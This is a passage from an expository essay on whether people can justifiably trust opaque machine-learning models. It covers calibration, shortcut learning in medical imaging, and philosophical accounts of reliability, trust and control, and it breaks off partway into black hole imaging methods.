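With $T = 1$, a score of 4 becomes a probability of 98%, and with $T = 2$, it becomes 88%. The developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of held-out cases. For one network that sorts images into 100 categories, this reduced the expected calibration error from about 17% to about 1%. $T$ does not change which answer gets the highest probability, and the developers can choose it without knowing why the network was overconfident. It corrects the network as a personal equation corrects a human observer, and it too can stop fitting when the cases change.

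Language models produce a probability for each possible next word, and these probabilities can be well calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions after the initial training on text. The error rose to 0.074 after further training to make the model a helpful assistant.

Most users see only the confidence that a model states in words, such as "I'm 95% sure". This is the model's report about itself, but anyone can check it against the answers, which they can't do with a stated reason. The results from 2025 are mixed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) asked models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got fewer than 4% right, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was around 90 percentage points. Other leading models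 also had gaps of more than 70 points. However, the organisers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so even a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on these.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. One possible reason is that a model that tries several approaches before it answers can use those attempts as evidence of how much difficulty it had.

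Training affects calibration because it rewards some ways of answering over others. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it always guesses. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual knowledge. The older model answered almost everything, with 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it ranks below the older model when only accuracy is counted.

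Mehul Damani and colleagues changed the incentive in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They asked a model to give a probability $q$ that its answer was correct, and trained it with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence earns −0.64, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. On one set of questions, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with this reward, at about the same accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar sets.

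The models in these studies are no longer the leading ones, so the figures are out of date, but the general lesson will probably last longer. The reliability of a model's stated confidence depends on how its developers trained it and which questions people ask, so a calibration curve from one set of questions may not apply to another.

### Right answers from the wrong clues

A model can perform very well by relying on something that happens to correlate with the right answer in the test data, which researchers call shortcut learning. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found an example in networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. About 1% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with 34% from another. The images also differed in ways unrelated to disease, such as the metal marker that technicians place in the corner, and a network could tell the two sources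 apart more than 99.9% of the time.

A standard measure for such tasks is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Someone who knew only which hospital each image came from would score 0.86 on these data. The network trained on both sources scored 0.93 on held-out images from the same hospitals, but only 0.82 at a third hospital system.

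The same mistake recurred in 2020 in networks for detecting COVID-19. Many developers took COVID-positive X-rays from one public collection and negative ones from another. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks in this way. The networks did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on images from elsewhere. Maps of the important regions highlighted text markers near the edges of the images and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as the lungs. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from scans with learned models and judged none of the models ready for clinical use.

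Effective treatment can also make a record misleading, as in the best-known case, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that patients with asthma are at *lower* risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

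Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A network that predicts 5% is correct on every held-out case and looks perfectly calibrated. If a hospital uses that prediction to send asthma patients home, 20% of them die. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

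### Whether more testing is enough

These cases support an argument that even someone who cares only about accuracy needs at least a partial explanation of how a judgement is made. A track record is evidence only about cases similar to those in the record, and which cases count as similar depends on what the judge relies on. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, its record applies only to hospitals where the marker goes with the disease, but if it relies on the lungs, the record applies to many more. Someone who doesn't know what the network relies on therefore doesn't know how widely its record applies.

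Developers can respond by testing more widely. Testing at an outside hospital showed that the COVID-19 networks' accuracy had fallen, without anyone having to look inside them. Researchers can also test what happens when people act on a network's output. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a network. Radiologists with the network found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial showed that using the network led to more detected cancers in the setting where doctors would use it, even though it did not explain any of the network's scores.

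The reply works less well for the asthma patients. Tests on old records from other hospitals would have confirmed the network's prediction, because those hospitals presumably treated asthma patients the same way. A trial in which doctors acted on the prediction would have revealed the error, but only by putting patients at risk. Rare failures are also hard to test for, because by the $3/n$ rule a trial needs thousands of independent cases to rule out a failure that affects one patient in a thousand, and those cases must include whatever triggers it.

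Still, the warning that prevented harm in this case came from a different model trained on the same data, not from an explanation of the network. Doctors understood the warning because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. DeGrave and colleagues likewise had reason to be suspicious as soon as they knew where the images came from. Proponents of explanation are right that a model's record needs outside information to show which cases it applies to. But knowledge of the data and the subject can often provide this without any account of the model's internal steps. An explanation of the model is most useful when it helps people decide which test to run next.

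Judging human experts by their records depends on similar background knowledge. A hospital that hires a radiologist from another city assumes that she does not diagnose pneumonia from the lettering on the film, and it seldom tests this. The assumption is usually safe because people know a good deal about how other people go wrong, but they have much less experience of how networks do.

### Learning when a tool errs

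People who work with an opaque tool every day may acquire some of this experience. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that trained judgement can make up for much of what users do not know about a system. Their main examples are military. In one, a system for spotting threats flags an unarmed person. The officer reviewing the video sees no weapon and takes no action, without needing to know why the system was wrong. They add that this ability cannot be written down as rules, since otherwise someone would probably have programmed it into the system. This makes it tacit in Polanyi's sense.

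Their case is philosophical, but experiments suggest that such judgement often fails. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Skill at reading mammograms gave some protection, but the radiologists had no chance to learn when this system tended to be wrong.

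A fluent explanation can make calibration worse. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal probabilities, people's judgements improved.

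By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, users can learn when to distrust a tool only if its errors follow a pattern and users find out about the errors soon enough. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested how the pattern of errors affects users in a game where people decided whether to accept a system's advice about objects on an assembly line. Players did better when the errors followed a simple rule and occurred every time the rule applied. Feedback is immediate for the officer with the video, who can see that there is no weapon, but a radiologist who overrules a network may not learn for a year whether that decision was right.

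Even a well-founded sense of a tool's errors may not last. In a related 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a system with a more accurate version could make the person and the system perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Bessel and Struve had to compare themselves again when their difference drifted over several years, but a network's errors can change overnight, and its users may not know.

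## Whether belief in an opaque result can be justified

Suppose a hospital has tested its network elsewhere and found it right on 97% of scans. The network then marks a new scan as suspicious, and nobody can say which of its millions of multiplications led to that result. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a doctor is entitled to believe the result, and on what grounds.

### The argument from opacity

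The sceptical argument has two premises.

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a process only if she can examine the steps that led to it.
2. Nobody can survey the steps of a large simulation or network.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the results of large simulations or networks.

The second premise is Humphreys's claim that such processes are essentially opaque to human beings, and most philosophers in this debate accept it. The first premise is harder to defend because it would make far too many ordinary beliefs unjustified. Someone who remembers where she parked can't examine the workings of her memory, so her belief would be unjustified, and the radiologist's judgement would be no more justified than the network's.

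In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) describes a weaker requirement that he thinks lies behind much work on explaining AI. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown her, directly or indirectly, the path through the program that led to it, and she has reason to think the program took that path. All her grounds then come from inside the program. Researchers can recover only fragments of that path in a large network, so this requirement would still rule out justified belief in most results. Durán proposes looking for the grounds outside the program.

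### Computational reliabilism

Durán's proposal applies reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, to computers. Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medicine in 2021. In the 2026 version, which covers learned models, belief in an output is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true, or at least adequate for the purpose. "System" here includes the people and practices around the program.

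Durán looks for "reliability indicators" to tell whether a system is reliable. The 2018 paper named four sources of these indicators: methods for checking a program against its specification and against the world, tests of whether results hold when the assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar programs, and expert knowledge. The 2026 version groups the indicators by whether they concern technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into a system, or the way a community examines its results.

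One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that links drugs, genes and diseases. In 2020 Peter Richardson and colleagues used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on established biology about how the virus enters cells and how the drug acts, which counts in its favour. Other scientists then debated the result. Ennio Favalli warned that baricitinib could also weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity, and Richardson's team largely accepted this limit.

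The debate came after the system had produced its output, so it could give people better evidence about whether to believe the result but could not make the process more reliable. Durán says that indicators either confer reliability or serve as a means of conferring it, and he declines to take a stronger position. But the difference between being reliable and having evidence of reliability matters here. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it, and who comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour argued that this belief is irrational even though a reliable process produced it.

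A doctor who trusts a network she knows nothing about is in much the same position, however good the network is. Computational reliabilism is more plausible if it also requires her, or someone she relies on, to have evidence that the network is reliable. This version requires access to the system's history but not to its internal steps, so it is still enough to reject the first premise of the sceptical argument.

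### Reliable over which cases

Durán adds that reliability is a tendency to produce true outputs over "an appropriate range of cases", not just a track record. It is difficult to say which range is appropriate.

Suppose the hospital's network is right on 97% of all scans, 90% of scans from portable machines, and 70% of portable scans of patients with scarred lungs. Tonight's patient has scarred lungs and was scanned on a portable machine. All three figures correctly describe the network, and the definition includes no rule for choosing which one determines whether the doctor's belief is justified. If we count only this scan, the network is either 100% or 0% reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made this difficulty, called the generality problem, a standard objection to reliabilism in 1998.

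A reliabilist can reply that the intended use should determine the range of cases. The hospital would use the narrowest group for which it has enough tested cases, here perhaps the patients with scarred lungs. This is sensible, but it works only for groups that someone has thought to separate. Nobody would have divided the pneumonia scans by metal marker without suspecting that the networks used it.

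Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

His hardest test case is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on the measure used earlier for the pneumonia networks, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

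Durán rejects this network as unreliable. It performs well technically, but it ignores what social scientists know about crime, including how much the label depends on laws and social conditions. He also argues that transparency would not help, because justifying an output by citing the functions that computed it is circular.

Durán is right to reject Wu and Zhang's network, but his definition doesn't explain why. If the network's outputs were true 95% of the time over the appropriate range, his definition would justify belief in them, whatever criminologists thought. A better objection is that the network's accuracy was measured over the wrong range. Wu and Zhang got the photographs of people without convictions from the web and the others from the police, so the network may have learned differences between the two kinds of photograph. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander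 Todorov pointed out in 2017 that in the published examples the men without convictions seemed to be smiling slightly. Knowing whether the network used the smiles would have helped to settle whether its results applied to anyone else. Durán concedes that a supporter of post-hoc explanation could make this kind of argument.

Another problem is that an average counts all errors equally. Humphreys was concerned about errors that are "statistically insignificant but serious". If the hospital's network misses 3 tumours in 1,000 scans, but those three are always the fastest-growing kind, it is right most of the time and still a bad guide. A reliabilist would have to weight errors by their consequences, but the bare definition includes no method for doing so.

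### Trusting an instrument before understanding it

Scientists have long trusted some instruments without a correct theory of how they work. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists used microscopes for many years before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how diffraction forms the image. They believed what they saw partly because they could act on it, for example by injecting fluid into a cell while they watched.

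Hacking's best-known example is a pattern of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which appears under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments use unrelated physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. To confirm that both show the same bodies, researchers put the sample on a tiny metal grid with labelled squares. Technicians make the grid by drawing a large one and shrinking it photographically, so they already know what it looks like. When the microscope shows the right labels in the right places, that is good evidence that it shows other small things correctly too.

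Similar checks are possible with a network. An engineer can remove the patch from a scan and see whether the score falls, and a biopsy tests the diagnosis by a different method. But a microscope that shows the grid correctly can also be trusted to show cells correctly, because light passes through the lens in the same way whatever is on the slide.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that networks lack this kind of guarantee. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on them, but on different grounds from those that justify relying on instruments or experts.

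He first considers whether a track record can justify belief in a network's result. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out cases but differently in use, so test scores can't be used to distinguish them. Extreme cases are also more common in some fields than people expect. Among 1,000 adults, nobody is ten times as tall as the average, but among 1,000 towns, a few may have more than ten times the average population. A test set drawn from data like the town populations can easily leave out cases that matter.

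Instruments such as Geiger counters and mercury thermometers rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas, the electron frees others, and the resulting avalanche produces a measurable charge. This process must occur whenever the conditions are right. Duede agrees with Hacking that people can trust such an instrument before they understand it, provided they have established the conditions under which it works consistently. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time could not adequately explain refraction.

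A simulation carries out a procedure, such as approximating the motion of a double pendulum in small steps. Scientists trust it because they know which equations it solves, why the approximation works and when it fails. They could in principle do the same calculations by hand, so it hardly matters that nobody can check the whole run. The sceptical argument is therefore weaker against simulations than against networks.

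Like a simulation, a neural network is a procedure that its developers can write down exactly. But they don't know what principles it follows or when those principles apply, so they can't trust it as they trust a simulation. No physical law guarantees that it will be right on the next input either. Tests on a million images do not show what it will do with an image slightly different from all of them. In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it.

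Duede admits that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, but holds that each part needs its own justification. This seems right, and it would answer the objection that a network which reads scans is physically connected to the patient through the scanner. The scanner's physics is a reason to trust the image, but it doesn't show that the network interprets the image correctly.

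He then compares networks with experts. If a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, her reputation and the approval of reviewers are good reasons to believe her, but only because somebody can check the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can check them in this way. Methods such as attribution only estimate how the output would change with a different input, and scientists do not usually evaluate a colleague's argument by guessing at it from how she would answer other questions.

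This account fits mathematicians much better than radiologists. Nurses in the neonatal unit deserved trust before anyone had listed the cues they used, and a chick sexer's employer never asked for her reasons. A network that classifies images is more like these experts than like a mathematician. The comparison is imperfect, because the nurses' colleagues could reasonably assume that they were responding to signs of illness, and a network's developers often can't make the same assumption about the network.

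Duede concludes that belief in a network's reliability needs a new kind of justification. He finds it promising that researchers have begun running experiments on the networks themselves, with methods scientists normally use to study nature. He leaves open how much such experiments would have to establish.

### Someone to answer for the result

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that even a well-tested network cannot answer for its results. Much modern research is done by teams in which no member can check everything the others do. Philosophers who study such research, beginning with John Hardwig in the 1980s, argue that it depends on trust between people who can answer for their work.

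Trust in this sense goes beyond reliance. A climber relies on a rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her. Scientists need trust because a colleague could fake data, work carelessly or steal ideas. They also depend on one another's value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more tumour. Training, peer review and written records of methods give them reasons for this trust, but the reviewers and record-keepers have to be trustworthy too.

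On this view, a scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand is trusting the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that this trust breaks down when a network is essentially opaque, because its developers do not fully understand how it works either, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. She thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use such systems but explain only why scientists can rely on them, not who is accountable.

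Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her network could form a single larger agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the human part can monitor the rest. A scientist will notice if her network calls a seagull a toaster, but she may miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, since people do not monitor their own memory. Koskinen replies that scientists normally use a new instrument without thinking about it only after they, or people they trust, have learned how it works, and nobody can learn this about an opaque network.

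Full understanding may be too much to ask. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for over a century without a satisfactory theory of how they work, but a doctor could still answer for giving the right dose and watching the patient. A developer could likewise answer for the choice of data, the tests and the warnings to users. Koskinen has a good reply in the case of values, because a developer who sets one threshold for the whole network may know only the overall balance between false alarms and missed tumours. The balance may be different for older women, without anyone having chosen or noticed it. Further tests could reveal this, so the gap in responsibility seems to be a matter of degree.

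### Opaque colleagues and teams of models

Human scientists cannot reliably report their own reasoning, and their colleagues trust them anyway. Koskinen replies that science does not normally accept a claim because of what went on in someone's head. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake biting its tail. Other chemists could disregard the reverie because the evidence for the ring was public and did not depend on how he had thought of it. When a network produces a claim, there may be no separate argument that others can examine.

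This reply works for Kekulé's ring but less well for routine observations. When a pathologist reports that a slide shows cancer, much of the evidence may come from her trained eye. Koskinen points out that scientific communities have developed methods for catching typical human errors, and she considers whether tests could do the same for networks. If they could, the remaining difference between experts and networks would be how well people know the ways each fails.

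Scientists also catch mistakes by disagreeing with one another. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that AI research should aim for diverse teams of models instead of one superior model, and that such teams would answer the worry about opacity. In their example, research on bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers almost disappeared after an influential 1954 study seemed to rule them out, but a few dissenters continued to pursue the explanation, which turned out to be correct. A team of models that approach a problem differently could likewise continue to pursue several hypotheses.

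Disagreement between models is useful even if all of them are opaque. If five networks agree on 96 of 100 scans, a radiologist knows which four to examine first. Agreement is much harder to interpret. Suppose three networks each make mistakes on 10% of scans. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only one scan in 1,000. If they all learned the same shortcut from the same images, they could all be wrong on the same one scan in ten. Hacking's two microscopes supported each other's results because they used unrelated physics, whereas networks trained on one collection of images may share the same flaws. A team of networks can therefore expose errors without providing the public argument that Koskinen asks for.

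### Degrees of control

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) asks how much control scientists keep over research that uses learned models. He sets two conditions for this control. *Tracking* requires a method or instrument to respond to the standards the scientific community accepts. *Tracing* requires at least one scientist to be able to understand, in terms of her discipline, how the method or instrument reached its result. A polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can compare each stage with current standards and explain how the stages led to the final product.

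Networks can fail either condition. A network that classifies a scan by something other than the signs of cancer isn't tracking medical standards. In psychiatry, researchers used to choose which quantities, such as cortical thickness, a model took from a brain image. If the network constructs its own quantities, researchers may not be able to work out what these are or whether they make psychiatric sense.

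Humphreys thought that computers may come to represent the world in ways that people cannot translate into their own terms, and that this pushes scientists away from the centre of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic because Humphreys concentrates on how networks process data and neglects other parts of the work that scientists still control. Ratti also warns that adopting these methods can commit scientists to choices that subtly change the aims of their field.

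Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, which makes it a more practical standard than full understanding. A method can also meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Once astronomers had subtracted their personal equations, their timings met a common standard, although nobody could trace the cause of the differences. This suggests that tracking matters more than tracing for deciding whether to believe a result, while tracing helps scientists find out why tracking has failed. Control doesn't guarantee success, since a method can be easy to trace and still turn out to be bad.

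### Evidence that links a model to the world

Many scientists want to understand why a phenomenon occurs as well as believe that it does. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits such understanding more than the model's opacity does.

She starts with a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board to stand for two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule never requires a majority of like neighbours. This shows how mild preferences *could* produce segregated cities. To show that they do, researchers needed evidence about where people move and why, and they began to collect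 it only years later. The model was completely transparent, but without that evidence it could not explain segregation in any real city.

Some ignorance about a model is harmless. A program can compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in several ways, and a climate scientist who uses the answer needn't know which. Sullivan accepts that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. But she argues that networks aren't that opaque, because developers know how they trained them and can find out roughly which parts of an input matter.

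She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

- One is Esteva and colleagues' network for detecting skin cancer. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the network can help to explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 diseases, including schizophrenia. It shows that prediction from records is possible, but the evidence about why these patterns go with disease is patchy. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because almost everyone gets tested for it at routine check-ups and so having had a test reveals little.
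- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from five photographs taken from dating sites. In pairs of one gay and one straight person, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. Other evidence is against that link, and some of the features the network used were matters of grooming.

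Sullivan concludes that understanding varies with the evidence for the link, since the opacity is the same in all three cases. The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because it never varies opacity while holding the link fixed. Dermatologists might learn much more from a readable model that was just as accurate on melanomas.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart raise a related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for the kind that comes with an explanation. In the melanoma case, much of the understanding does seem to come from what dermatologists already knew. Sullivan answers that Schelling's model still explains something after the evidence has been gathered, and that a network does too. The reply is stronger for Schelling's model,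 because anyone can identify the mechanism that the evidence confirmed. With a network, researchers first have to find out which pattern to look for evidence of.

### When errors cost more

Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the consequences of being wrong affect how much transparency a model needs. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk.

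A simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that a hypothesis is true, $a$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $r$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)a < pr, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+r}$$

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to be above 95%.

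Sullivan concludes that opaque models need more evidence from outside the model, including better data, when the stakes are higher. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, for example, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that a third person's judgement from the licence photograph might contain fewer errors. Sullivan adds that deciding what counts as an error here also involves social and political questions about race, so more data would not settle it.

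When the stakes are higher, researchers also need a better account of what the model relies on. They have to know that the model uses a pattern before they can check whether that pattern holds in the world. The handwriting reader at a post office needs little of this scrutiny, but the orientation network needs a great deal, because governments and others have used theories about faces and character to justify persecution. Its developers found that hairstyle and make-up in the photographs counted heavily, so the network was poor evidence for a theory about the shape of the face.

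More tests from outside may not be enough when the stakes are higher, because researchers need to know what to test for. They could have photographed everyone with the same hairstyle and no make-up and measured how far the accuracy fell, but somebody had to suspect the hairstyles first. Looking at what the network used is one way to form such suspicions.

The available methods do not always meet this requirement. Rudin's example of the husky and the flute shows that a map of important regions can look the same for two different labels. Sullivan concludes that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses and inadequate for others. Her argument covers only explaining and understanding phenomena, not whether a doctor may act on an opaque prediction. For that decision, high stakes can sometimes favour the more accurate model even if it is harder to explain.

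### Suggesting a result and proving it

A scientist can avoid most of these difficulties by using a network only to suggest an idea and then testing it by other means. Philosophers have long separated discovery, the way someone comes upon a hypothesis, from justification, the grounds for accepting it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede argues that opacity is harmless when a network contributes only to discovery, but remains a serious problem when scientists treat an output itself as a claim that needs support from the process behind it. Koskinen agrees, and limits her own worries to cases where the network has to supply the justification.

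In 2020, BenevolentAI's software identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Doctors soon had better evidence from the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned more than 8,000 hospital patients to usual care with or without the drug. Within 28 days, 12% of the patients who received it had died, compared with 14% of the others. People can find this evidence convincing without knowing anything about the software.

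In mathematics, a proof can settle whether to believe an opaque result. Alex Davies and a team of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians described a case from knot theory in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Mathematicians describe it with quantities that stay the same however the string bends. Some are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a special way. Others come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. Before this work, nobody knew of a close connection between the two kinds.

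The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78% of the time, much better than guessing, which suggested a connection. An attribution method then indicated that three of the geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by no more than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant.

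The conjecture held on several large sets of knots, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it, then found and proved a corrected version:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \cdot \text{vol}(K) \cdot \text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma(K)$ is the signature of the knot $K$, $\text{vol}(K)$ is its volume, and $c$ is the same constant for every knot. The quantity $\text{inj}(K)$ measures, roughly, how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and the gap can be larger for knots where that space is very narrow.

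The attribution method could have been misleading, and the network was wrong more than a fifth of the time. Neither is a reason to doubt the theorem, because the proof does not depend on the network. The false conjecture also shows how little the successful tests had established, since it held for many thousands of knots but failed for knots of a kind that the team had not sampled.

But a proof justifies only the theorem it proves. If mathematicians let networks choose which conjectures to work on, they could end up never looking for some theorems, for reasons they cannot see. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a similar fear, that scientists will concentrate on the questions AI handles well and mistake them for all the questions worth asking. Independent checks can also be too expensive. A biologist can test one predicted protein structure in the laboratory, but nobody can test all of the more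 than 200 million structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted. For most of them, scientists have to rely on AlphaFold's record and the confidence scores it reports.

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the checking. Some AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. A reader doesn't need to know how the system found the proof, but she has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a different statement. The check may have too many steps for her to follow, but people wrote its rules and know why they are sound, so she can trust it on the grounds that Duede gives for trusting a simulation.

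Proofs that a model writes in ordinary prose could contain errors, because no program has checked them. Mathematicians can look for gaps in them, as they would in a colleague's paper. Until they do, a reader's main reason to believe such a result is the model's record on other problems. The formally checked results are a limited guide to that record, because they may have been easier to prove or to translate into Lean.

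## An example from black hole imaging

Astronomers cannot check their images of black holes against a closer view. A mathematician, by contrast, can settle a network's conjecture with a proof, and a hospital can compare its network's readings with biopsies. Making the images also combines expert choices, opaque simulations and, increasingly, machine learning.

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a group of radio telescopes on several continents that observe together. In 2019 its scientists published the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark patch inside a bright ring of glowing gas. This black hole, M87*, is at the centre of the galaxy M87. In 2022 they published an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) use both cases in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* to ask when scientists can trust a method whose workings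 they cannot follow.

### Why the data fit many images

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine, running in different directions. Each pair of telescopes measures how strong one of these patterns is and where its stripes fall. This measurement, called a visibility, is

$$V(u,v) = \iint e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)} I(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

where $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the sky at one point, and $u$ and $v$ are the east–west and north–south distances between the two telescopes as seen from the source, counted in wavelengths. Telescopes that are further apart measure finer stripes. With visibilities for every $u$ and $v$, a computer could recover the image exactly.

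In April 2017, telescopes at only five places observed M87*, which gave ten pairs of places. As the Earth rotated each night, the distances between the telescopes as seen from M87* changed, which supplied more patterns, but most were still missing. The ring is also only about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the size of an orange on the Moon as seen from the Earth.

Suppose an image has three dots, and an instrument measures only their total brightness, which is 6, and the difference in brightness between the outer two, which is 0. The images (2, 2, 2), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 6, 0) all fit these measurements, although the first is flat, the second has a dark centre and the third is a single bright spot. (4, −2, 4) also fits, but the astronomer can rule it out by assuming that brightness is never negative. Someone who prefers smooth images will choose (2, 2, 2), and someone who prefers as few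 bright dots as possible will choose (0, 6, 0).

Real data allow fewer images. In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) constructed four very different shapes (a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs) that all reproduce the main rises and falls in the strength of M87*'s visibilities. None of them matches the data in every respect, so the data do exclude many images, but they still leave more than one.

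Every imaging method therefore adds assumptions. CLEAN, which radio astronomers have used since the 1970s, builds an image out of bright points. The analyst decides where the program may place them and when it should stop. A newer family of methods, regularised maximum likelihood, searches for the image $I$ that minimises

$$J(I) = \sum_D \alpha_D\,\chi^2_D(I) - \sum_R \beta_R\,S_R(I)$$

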